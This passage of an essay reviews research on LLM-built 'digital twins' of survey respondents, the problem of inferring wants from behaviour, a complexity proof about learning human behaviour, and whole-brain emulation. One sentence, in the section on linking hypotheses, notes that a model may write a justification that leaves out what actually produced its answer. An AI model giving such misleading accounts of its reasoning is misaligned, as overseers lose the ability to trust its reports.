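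Comparing a twin's answers with the generic answer shows how much the twin relies on stereotypes. Peng and colleagues' full twins stayed close to twins built from demographics alone (an average distance of 0.132), as if the model had largely ignored the other 500 answers. In Park and colleagues' study, twins built from a short self-description also leaned strongly towards demographic predictions. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

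Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance. Part of this may follow from the lack of individuation, because a model that stays near the average will do better for people who are near the average. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when twins had only demographics, but by 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. The participants' own consistency also differed between groups, by 3.5 points.

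The ideological biases went beyond a lean to the left or right. Compared with the people they represented, Peng and colleagues' twins rated others as more trustworthy, hiring algorithms as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers on 92 questions linked to ideology, but such a test would not detect a general bias in favour of technology.

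Hyper-rationality is the tendency of simulated people to be better informed or more rational than the people they stand for. In two of Peng and colleagues' studies with factual questions, the twins tended to know all the answers. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one more popular. For example, if a café sells a small coffee for £3 and a large one for £5, adding a medium one for £4.90 makes the large one look like a bargain, so real customers are more likely to buy it.

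The twins did show some human biases in famous experiments. People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in GPT-4.1's training data. A researcher who tested twins only on textbook experiments would therefore overestimate how well they imitate people.

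In Park and colleagues' games, hyper-rationality meant choosing whatever earns the most money. Interviews and surveys did not reduce it, and fine-tuning replaced it with too much generosity. The term therefore refers to at least two problems, knowing too much and misjudging how selfish people are, and fixing one may not fix the other.

Simulated opinions also fit together too neatly, a problem that Park and colleagues measured but Peng and colleagues did not list. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 for the real participants, 0.36 for twins built from demographics, and 0.21 for twins built from interviews and surveys. Real people hold many odd combinations of views, so a population of such twins would look more divided into ideological camps than the real one.

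Experts can't easily correct for these distortions by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five experiments for humans and for their digital twins. The effect on humans was within the margin of error of their predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins was outside it in three.

### Why the two studies disagree

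Three differences could explain why Park and colleagues' twins did so much better: how the researchers measured success, which model they used, and how closely the questions were related to the information in the prompt.

The results differ partly because of the measure used. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20. But the 0.86 appears to be based on the pattern of the five traits within each person. Twins built from demographics reached 0.73 on this measure, although their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample's average for everyone. This would be expected if most people have a similar pattern, such as scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism.

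A fairer comparison uses the polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two sets of graded answers would correlate if people answered on a continuous scale. Statisticians normally calculate it for one question at a time, across people. For graded GSS questions, it was 0.64 for the best-informed Claude twins, while participants' own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. Polychoric correlations tend to be higher than ordinary ones, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

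Newer models probably explain little of the difference between Park and colleagues' results and those of Peng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original 500 questions. Their highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned down. Park and colleagues' results also held up with the much smaller Qwen model, which scored 69.0 per cent without fine-tuning. However, Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng and colleagues tried, and it might do much better on their questions.

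The best-supported explanation is that the prompts differed in how relevant their information was to the questions. When Park and colleagues' twins predicted someone's answer to a GSS question, their prompts included that person's answers to other GSS questions about politics, religion and family. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues' twins predicted reactions to a hiring algorithm or a news story mainly from personality and reasoning tests. These twins did relatively badly on political questions, about which their prompts contained little beyond the person's party and ideology.

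The games in Park and colleagues' study support this explanation. The fuller information helped greatly with the survey questions but not with the games. The model's general ability can't account for that difference, because the people, the model and the interviews were the same for both.

Peng and colleagues also tested decision trees, giving them the same 500 answers and training them on up to 650 other people's answers to the question they had to predict. The average correlation was still below 0.29. A GPT-4.1 twin with no such training did as well as trees trained on about 180 people. So GPT-4.1 made reasonable use of the 500 answers, but those answers seem to contain little information about the new questions.

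Unstable answers may have contributed to the low correlations, because random slips can't be predicted, but they can't be the main reason. In the standard statistical model of measurement error, the highest possible correlation between forecasts and people's answers is the square root of the correlation between those answers and the same people's answers on a retest. For instability alone to have limited the trees to 0.29, the retest correlation would have to be only about 0.08 (0.29²), but it is 0.76 for graded GSS questions. The 500 answers may still contain more information that the trees couldn't find because 650 people were too few.

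Models can do well from very little information when it is closely related to what they have to predict. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales in the simulated answers strongly resembled those in the real ones. This shows that the models have learned which traits tend to go together, but they could still be wrong about many individuals.

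Peng and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can test newer models on it. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same 500 answers and the same new questions would show how much of the disagreement is due to the model. Researchers could measure the effect of the information separately by interviewing one group of people, asking them both the GSS questions and Peng and colleagues' questions, and repeating both sets of questions two weeks later.

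### What an interview leaves out

A twin built from an interview depends on what the person chose to say and how the model interprets it. Researchers at St Petersburg State University and two partner institutes examined this in a study of 645 people, published in the journal *IEEE Access*. They interviewed each person, measured 38 traits, values and attitudes with psychological questionnaires, and had five language models predict the questionnaire answers from the interview.

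The models did best on traits that people show fairly directly in what they say about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion, according to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, a Russian news report based on the university's account. The models did worse on hidden anxiety, the pursuit of pleasure, ideas about fairness and less obvious motives. Global Times' *SPbU scientists test how accurately AI can create psychological profile of person* (2026) gives a similar ranking. Neither report includes accuracy figures, so they don't show how large the differences were.

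The models also idealised people. They overestimated kindness and honesty, and underestimated materialism and the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Peng and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. Their twins matched people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed more likely to choose that answer.

Post-training may partly explain the idealisation, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. But interviewees also try to make a good impression, which might mislead a human reader too. If psychologists predicted the questionnaire answers from the same transcripts, comparing their predictions with the models' would show how much of the idealisation is specific to the models.

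Longer excerpts from an interview did not always improve the forecasts. CNews reports that a shorter, more relevant selection worked better for some of the 38 measures. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the original 500 questions and answers did roughly as well as the full text. These results fit the other evidence that a few relevant facts help more than many unrelated ones.

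The result on hidden anxiety comes closest to the unstated motives that sceptics have in mind, but the questionnaires record only what people say about themselves. So the anxiety the models missed was anxiety that people admitted on a form but did not make obvious in conversation. If someone also concealed their anxiety on the questionnaire, or had never recognised it, a model that described them as calm would be marked correct.

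## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the mind behind it

Different processes can produce the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what people do is not enough to determine how and why they do it. For example, someone can conceal their anxiety on every questionnaire.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that many different procedures can sort the same list. One way to sort a hand of cards is to slide each card into its place among those already in order. Another is to pick out the lowest card, then the lowest of the rest, and so on. Both methods produce the same order, so someone who sees only the cards before and after can't tell which one the player used.

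Timing can help distinguish between methods that produce the same result. For example, sorting ten cards that are already in order takes 9 comparisons if you slide each card into place, but 45 if you repeatedly pick out the lowest. Psychologists similarly use response times and errors to choose between theories that predict the same choices. Such evidence narrows the possibilities but can't reduce them to one, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations.

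### Whether better prediction leads to explanation

Orr and colleagues think that a model that predicts behaviour does not help explain that behaviour unless it proposes a mechanism. Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, called accounts that only reproduce behaviour "explanation from the outside".

Orr and colleagues argue that if a network like Centaur predicted people's choices no better than chance, the fault could lie in its training data, fine-tuning, design or any of its 70 billion internal numbers, none of which is a claim about people. They therefore call the model "not even wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. The Rescorla–Wagner model, by contrast, is based on the claim that people correct an estimate in proportion to their error. If experiments show that they don't, psychologists know which claim to give up.

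Small errors can be valuable for the same reason. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, which helped physicists replace his account of gravity with Einstein's. A flexible statistical model of Mercury's recorded positions would have fit the discrepancy along with the rest of the data, without revealing a problem with Newton's theory.

A predictive model can still help researchers find an explanation. Suppose a theory of gambling predicts 65 per cent of people's choices. The rest may be random, or the theory may be missing something. If a network predicts 80 per cent, some of the theory's misses were not random. Psychologists call using a model to find such misses scientific regret minimisation. Although Oh and Gobet agree that predicting choices is not explaining them, they recommend using their own models in this way. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur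 when they improved their formula for expert ratings. The formula was the explanation, and Centaur's predictions only showed where an earlier version went wrong.

Networks may also help because they can take in richer situations than most theories can. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that theories based on simplified experiments may not hold elsewhere. It cites a study in which people made very different moral judgements about a runaway trolley when they saw it in virtual reality than when they read about it. A theory that perfectly explained the answers to the written story would still have missed this difference.

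Shah and colleagues, citing a review of cognitive modelling with AI by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, stress that researchers need a "linking hypothesis", which states how a model's output corresponds to something measured in people. For example, researchers have given language models a visual reasoning test converted into rows of digits. To find out whether the same problems are hard for models and people, they could compare error rates. They could also compare the time people take with the probability a model assigns to the right answer, or with the length of its written reasoning. A model may resemble people on one measure but not on another. Written reasoning is especially risky evidence because a model may reach an answer first and then write a justification that leaves out what led to that answer.

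Overall accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose two theories make the same predictions on 90 of 100 questions and different predictions on the other 10. A model that matches people on all of the 90 and none of the 10 scores 90 per cent, but it fails on the only questions that could distinguish the theories. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend judging models mainly on such critical questions, then comparing versions with and without a given component. Without this work, more accurate predictions will not amount to an explanation.

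### Separating wants from plans

Everyday explanations of behaviour usually mention what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work this out from behaviour alone. They describe a person with three terms:

- the policy π is what the person does in every possible situation;
- the reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it;
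- the planner p is whatever turns these wants into actions, including all the person's mistakes and biases.

An explanation fits the person if its planner and reward together produce the policy:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict every action. The observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Suppose Martin smokes on his breaks at work and, whenever anyone asks, says that he wants to quit. At least five explanations fit.

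| What Martin wants | How he turns his wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To quit | Sensibly, except that craving overrides him when cigarettes are within reach |
| To smoke, and to avoid being lectured | Sensibly, so he tells people what they want to hear |
| Nothing | He smokes and says he wants to quit regardless of what he wants |
| To smoke on breaks and to say he wants to quit | He always does what he wants most |
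| To do neither of those things | He always does what he wants least |

Explanations like the last three, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "degenerate", can be constructed for anyone's behaviour. The fourth gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner chooses the action with the highest reward. The fifth changes the 1s to −1s, and its planner chooses the action with the lowest reward. The third uses a planner that ignores the reward, so it would explain Martin's behaviour just as well if his only wish were to keep a lighthouse. Every possible set of wants is therefore compatible with everything he does.

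Martin's own statement doesn't settle the matter, because it is also part of his behaviour. Suppose he also asks his wife to hide his cigarettes. Most people would take this as strong evidence that he wants to quit, but they would be assuming that people act sensibly when they are calm.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, the degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit Martin. Any explanation that fits him contains enough information to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. A degenerate explanation is only a line or two of code longer than that program.

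Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If −p is a planner that reverses all wants before acting on them, then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

One explanation of Martin's behaviour is that he wants to quit but gives in to craving. An explanation in which he wants the reverse of everything and his planner is also reversed fits equally well, because the two reversals cancel out. Simplicity barely distinguishes between the two explanations.

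These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages, in which such reversals take little code. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than degenerate ones because they have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, a sensible explanation would have to specify that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

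Uncertainty about what someone wants makes it harder to help them. Suppose a household robot can either hide Martin's cigarettes or buy him more, and he loses 1 unit of whatever he values if it chooses wrongly. If the robot tosses a coin, his expected loss is 0.5 whether or not he wants to quit, and no other strategy has a smaller expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that, whatever a helper does, the person could have preferences that make the expected loss at least half the worst possible loss.

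### What people assume about one another

Every day, people judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that people did not learn from observation alone. In Martin's case, for example, people might assume that cravings make someone act against their plans and that people rarely lie when they have nothing to gain.

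Developers could build such assumptions into a machine, or the machine could learn them from text. Many novels and advice columns describe people who want to quit and can't, and give the writer's judgement of what those people want. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that the language models they tested inferred people's wants from their choices much as other people do. The theorem allows this, but it implies that the machine would be adopting people's assumptions without independent evidence that they are true.

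The assumptions also don't always give one answer. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds when they heard the opposing argument. A machine that learned from all of these people would still need some way to choose between their views.

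Another reply is that observers can look at more than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants to win money, she must be relying on the odds that he doesn't have the tens. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she must be taking his confidence as a sign that he does. Her call fits either of these opposite desires.

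If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. But the reader would have to know that the part labelled "card estimate" actually estimates the cards. For a human Alice, neuroscientists would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

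The theorem places no limit on predicting behaviour, because it starts from perfect predictions. But nobody has seen what Martin does in every situation, so ideas about what he wants help to predict the rest. If a new drug removed his craving, the first explanation in the table predicts that he would stop smoking and the second that he would carry on. The three degenerate explanations only restate known behaviour, so they cannot predict the drug's effect. This is a good practical reason to prefer sensible explanations, but it does not rule out their opposites, which make the same predictions in every situation.

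### A proof about learning human behaviour

Perfect prediction of human behaviour may be impossible in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that a machine can't learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. If they are right, people who expect data and computing power to produce a model of the psyche are relying on a false assumption.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. Some methods take twice as many steps each time n increases by one. A problem of size 20 then takes about a million steps, and a problem of size 100 takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

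The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, described in up to n binary digits, with something that a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. If B contains 10 behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> contains 2 of them, a random choice from B is humanlike 20 per cent of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation in digits. The margin can be very small. If it is 1/n and situations are 100 digits long, the program has to be humanlike only 21 per cent of the time.

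The other assumptions also make Dr Ingenia's task easier. They are that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and that her data contain no errors. She may also use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet, and the method doesn't have to work every time.

The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this puzzle, a source produces strings of digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the label every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The proof then goes as follows:

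1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, contrary to Hirahara's result.
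6. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. They add that modelling perception, language and reasoning separately wouldn't solve the problem, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and put them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which they argue is impossible.

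### Whether the proof is about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2 of the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on these, just as someone who quickly learns foreign languages may be unable to break a code.

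There are two ways to read the proof, and neither supports the conclusion. If Dr Ingenia's method must work on data from any source, the proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the method only has to work on human behaviour, step 2 depends on human behaviour being as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof gives no reason to think it is.

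Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs". Every step still holds, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to label photographs. Yet networks learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, more than a decade ago. The proof would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

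Networks succeeded with photographs partly because their design gave them built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, that suited the task. Like photographs, human behaviour has a regular structure. For example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that suitable biases exist for learning human behaviour in general, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. Their proof requires that a fast process be able to generate the examples, as human thinking presumably does, so the data can't be completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is too weak. A fast program can also produce scrambled codes that nobody can learn to predict, and human behaviour may be nothing like them.

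A defender could point out that people can produce such codes too, by following the instructions with pen and paper. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, neither a machine nor the person's closest friends will learn to predict the result, so this doesn't show that a model of the person has failed. The task may become much easier if the data include the key or the person's working.

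According to a 2024 Neerlandistiek report on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem applies only "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Someone who wants to learn human behaviour would look for such assumptions. Van Rooij and Guest still relied on the theorem in a 2026 article for psychologists. Van Rooij warned against using AI "as if it's a cheat code" when Radboud University announced the article.

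Guerzhoy's objection seems right to me. The proof rules out a fast method that learns from every source a fast process could generate, but it does not rule out a method suited to people in particular. Children learn to behave like other people within a few years, so suitable biases for that task exist. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those biases, and that engineers may never find them. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

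The theorem also concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. It does not give a size at which the task becomes impossible, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular situation, such as a dinner party, is too complicated. For the same reason, a model that beats chance in simple laboratory games does not refute it. Guerzhoy has not proved that human behaviour is learnable and does not claim to have.

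### Davidson on psychological laws

The philosopher Donald Davidson set a different kind of limit. In *Mental Events* (1970), he argued that there are no strict psychological laws. A strict law has no exceptions and doesn't need the words "other things being equal". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To work out what someone believes and wants, an interpreter has to make all of the person's beliefs, wants and actions fit together in a reasonable way.
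2. A new piece of evidence can therefore lead the interpreter to revise any of the earlier conclusions.
3. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard. A scientist who measures a voltage in the brain doesn't ask whether the voltage is reasonable.
4. So no strict law can connect beliefs and wants with physical states of the brain.
5. Physical events such as a stroke or a loud noise also affect what people think, so psychology can't have strict laws of its own that leave them out.

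Suppose Martin says he wants to quit smoking, then buys a packet of cigarettes the next morning. An interpreter might decide he wants to quit less than he says, or that he is buying them for a friend. Which explanation is more plausible depends on everything else the interpreter knows about him.

In a later essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief cause him to let go, but he does not choose to. So it is not a strict law that people act on purpose whenever a want, and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause what they do. Davidson doubted that anyone could list all the exceptions in psychological terms.

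Davidson thought that an interpreter must assume people are mostly coherent and mostly right about the world, because otherwise there would be no basis for attributing beliefs or wants to them. By that standard, explaining Martin's smoking by saying that he always does what he wants least does not describe a mind. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept Davidson's assumption as one of the shared assumptions that people need, but it still would not settle whether Martin wants to quit or is only being polite.

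A statistical model does not need strict laws. A model that gives Martin a 70 per cent chance of smoking on his next break can be useful even though he sometimes doesn't smoke. Davidson accepted that people rely on such rough generalisations. Biologists also explain a great deal with generalisations that have exceptions, so the lack of strict laws does not prevent psychology from explaining behaviour.

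Psychology's lack of strict laws limits how far anyone can trust a model's probabilities. Half of any large sample of radon-222 decays in about 3.8 days, regardless of place or time, but the proportion of smokers who manage to quit within a year changes with tobacco prices, legislation and new treatments. A model trained on smokers from one decade may therefore be wrong about the next, and more data from the first decade would not correct it.

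Davidson also believed that every mental event is a physical event and that, described in physical terms, it falls under strict physical laws. His argument therefore leaves open whether a detailed enough physical model could predict every movement of Martin's hand. Even if it could, someone would still have to interpret those movements to know whether Martin had decided to quit.

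## Modelling the brain and the argument from complex systems

Davidson left open whether a detailed enough physical model could predict every movement of Martin's hand. Some neuroscientists hope to build such a model by copying the brain rather than by learning from behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan to scan one particular brain in detail, then build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof concerns learning from examples of behaviour, so it would not apply to this method.

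*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably make one up. An emulation would either contain the physical trace of the memory or report having no such memory. A diary, like the two-hour interview used to build a digital twin, holds far less information than the person's brain.

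### What an emulation has to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a state x that changes from one moment to the next:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

I is the input from the senses and O is the output, such as a movement. A second system simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. It emulates the brain if its internal rule also matches f, the brain's own internal rule.

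A brain emulation is a mechanistic model, but its builders might not understand how it works, just as someone can copy a clock gear by gear without knowing why it keeps time.

Anyone building a model of the brain has to decide how small the copied parts should be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, and the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time rises steeply with each finer level.

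| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires and how its connections pass on the signal | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | Also the currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Single molecules | Also the position of each molecule | 10<sup>43</sup> |

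Most experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap thought an emulation would need one of the levels in the first three rows, so their expectations of the computing power required differed by a factor of up to ten million. The fastest supercomputers now perform slightly more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million operations per second if the model treats it as a single point, and 4 million if the model divides it into five compartments. At those rates, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Memory is a tighter limit. Simulating a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes, several times what a single top-end graphics chip holds.

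All of these estimates assume that the model can leave out everything below the chosen level, an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds for computers, since a program can reproduce the logic of an old games console without modelling the currents in its chips, but not for turbulent fluids, in which tiny eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the assumption fails for brains at every workable level.

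### Measuring a brain

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. To map a brain's wiring, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

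The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images of a human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

A wiring map comes from a dead brain, so researchers have to record activity while the animal is still alive. As of autumn 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each time a neuron fired. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025) describes such recordings as plausible within a few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons.

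### Worm, fly and mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to model the worm at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if modelling it was still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open.

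BAAIWorm, released in 2024, is one of the most complete worm models. It has 136 neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards an attractive chemical. Its developers could test only five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. They adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled that of a worm. The model can't yet reproduce other worm behaviour, such as learning to avoid a smell they associate with harm.

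Other researchers train networks to predict a worm's neural activity from its earlier activity, without modelling the underlying biology. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could forecast up to about 20 seconds of activity. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that forecasting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers now have complete wiring maps for both sexes. Philip Shiu and colleagues used one of these maps to build a model of the whole brain, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly start feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions. But the model contains nothing that corresponds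 to hunger, so it can't explain why a fly that has just eaten ignores the same sugar.

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections detected by software, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the area while the mouse watched films. Members of the same project trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new films and to unfamiliar images such as moving dots. The network models part of the visual system, but it doesn't copy the brain's wiring or produce behaviour.

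### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who first led it, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain could be ready within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims, and new leaders moved it away from the original goal.

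The project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services for neuroscientists, and models that surgeons were testing to guide epilepsy operations, but it did not simulate a human brain. Markram's separate Blue Brain Project published a detailed simulation in 2015, but of only about 31,000 rat neurons.

These results count against Markram's timetable more than against brain emulation itself. In 2013 nobody had a complete map of an adult fly's brain, let alone the measurements needed to model a human one.

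### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which, but it shows much less about how strongly one neuron affects another, how readily each one fires and which chemicals are circulating around them. In a 2004 study, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled a small circuit that drives a lobster's stomach. They kept the wiring fixed and tried about 20 million combinations of settings for the neurons and their connections. About 450,000 combinations produced a lifelike rhythm, and many of these had very different settings. Knowing both the wiring and the rhythm would therefore not be enough to work out the settings in a particular lobster.

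Even in the worm, signals often differ from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to. Francesco Randi and colleagues found this by using light to activate neurons one at a time and measuring the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend experiments that disturb neurons and measure the effects, since watching a brain often doesn't provide enough information to set a model's values.

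Some details must matter very little, because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their neural connections, yet both crawl, feed and lay eggs. Researchers don't yet know which details an emulation could safely omit.

### The argument that emulation is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that better measurements would not help. Their target is artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as intelligent as people or about as good at coping with the world around them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

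1. Such a machine needs intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the rest of the nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
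6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

They mean that it will never be possible, and they say the same of machines with the general intelligence of a crow. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to calculate what a brain will do.

Their book lists seven marks of a complex system, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises:

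- the system gains and loses parts, and the kinds of parts can change;
- different kinds of parts interact in different ways and can take on new functions;
- several of the basic forces of physics act in it together;
- averaging over its possible states does not predict the path it will take;
- a supply of energy keeps it from settling into balance;
- its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing;
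- it is chaotic, so that small differences at the start can become large ones later.

A brain seems to fit most of this list. It grows and prunes connections, runs on a constant supply of sugar and oxygen, and changes with each conversation.

### Practical and logical impossibility

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved by contradiction that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. In his view they show at most that current mathematics can't model such systems perfectly. To rule out future methods, they cite the opinion of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg,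 which is not a proof either.

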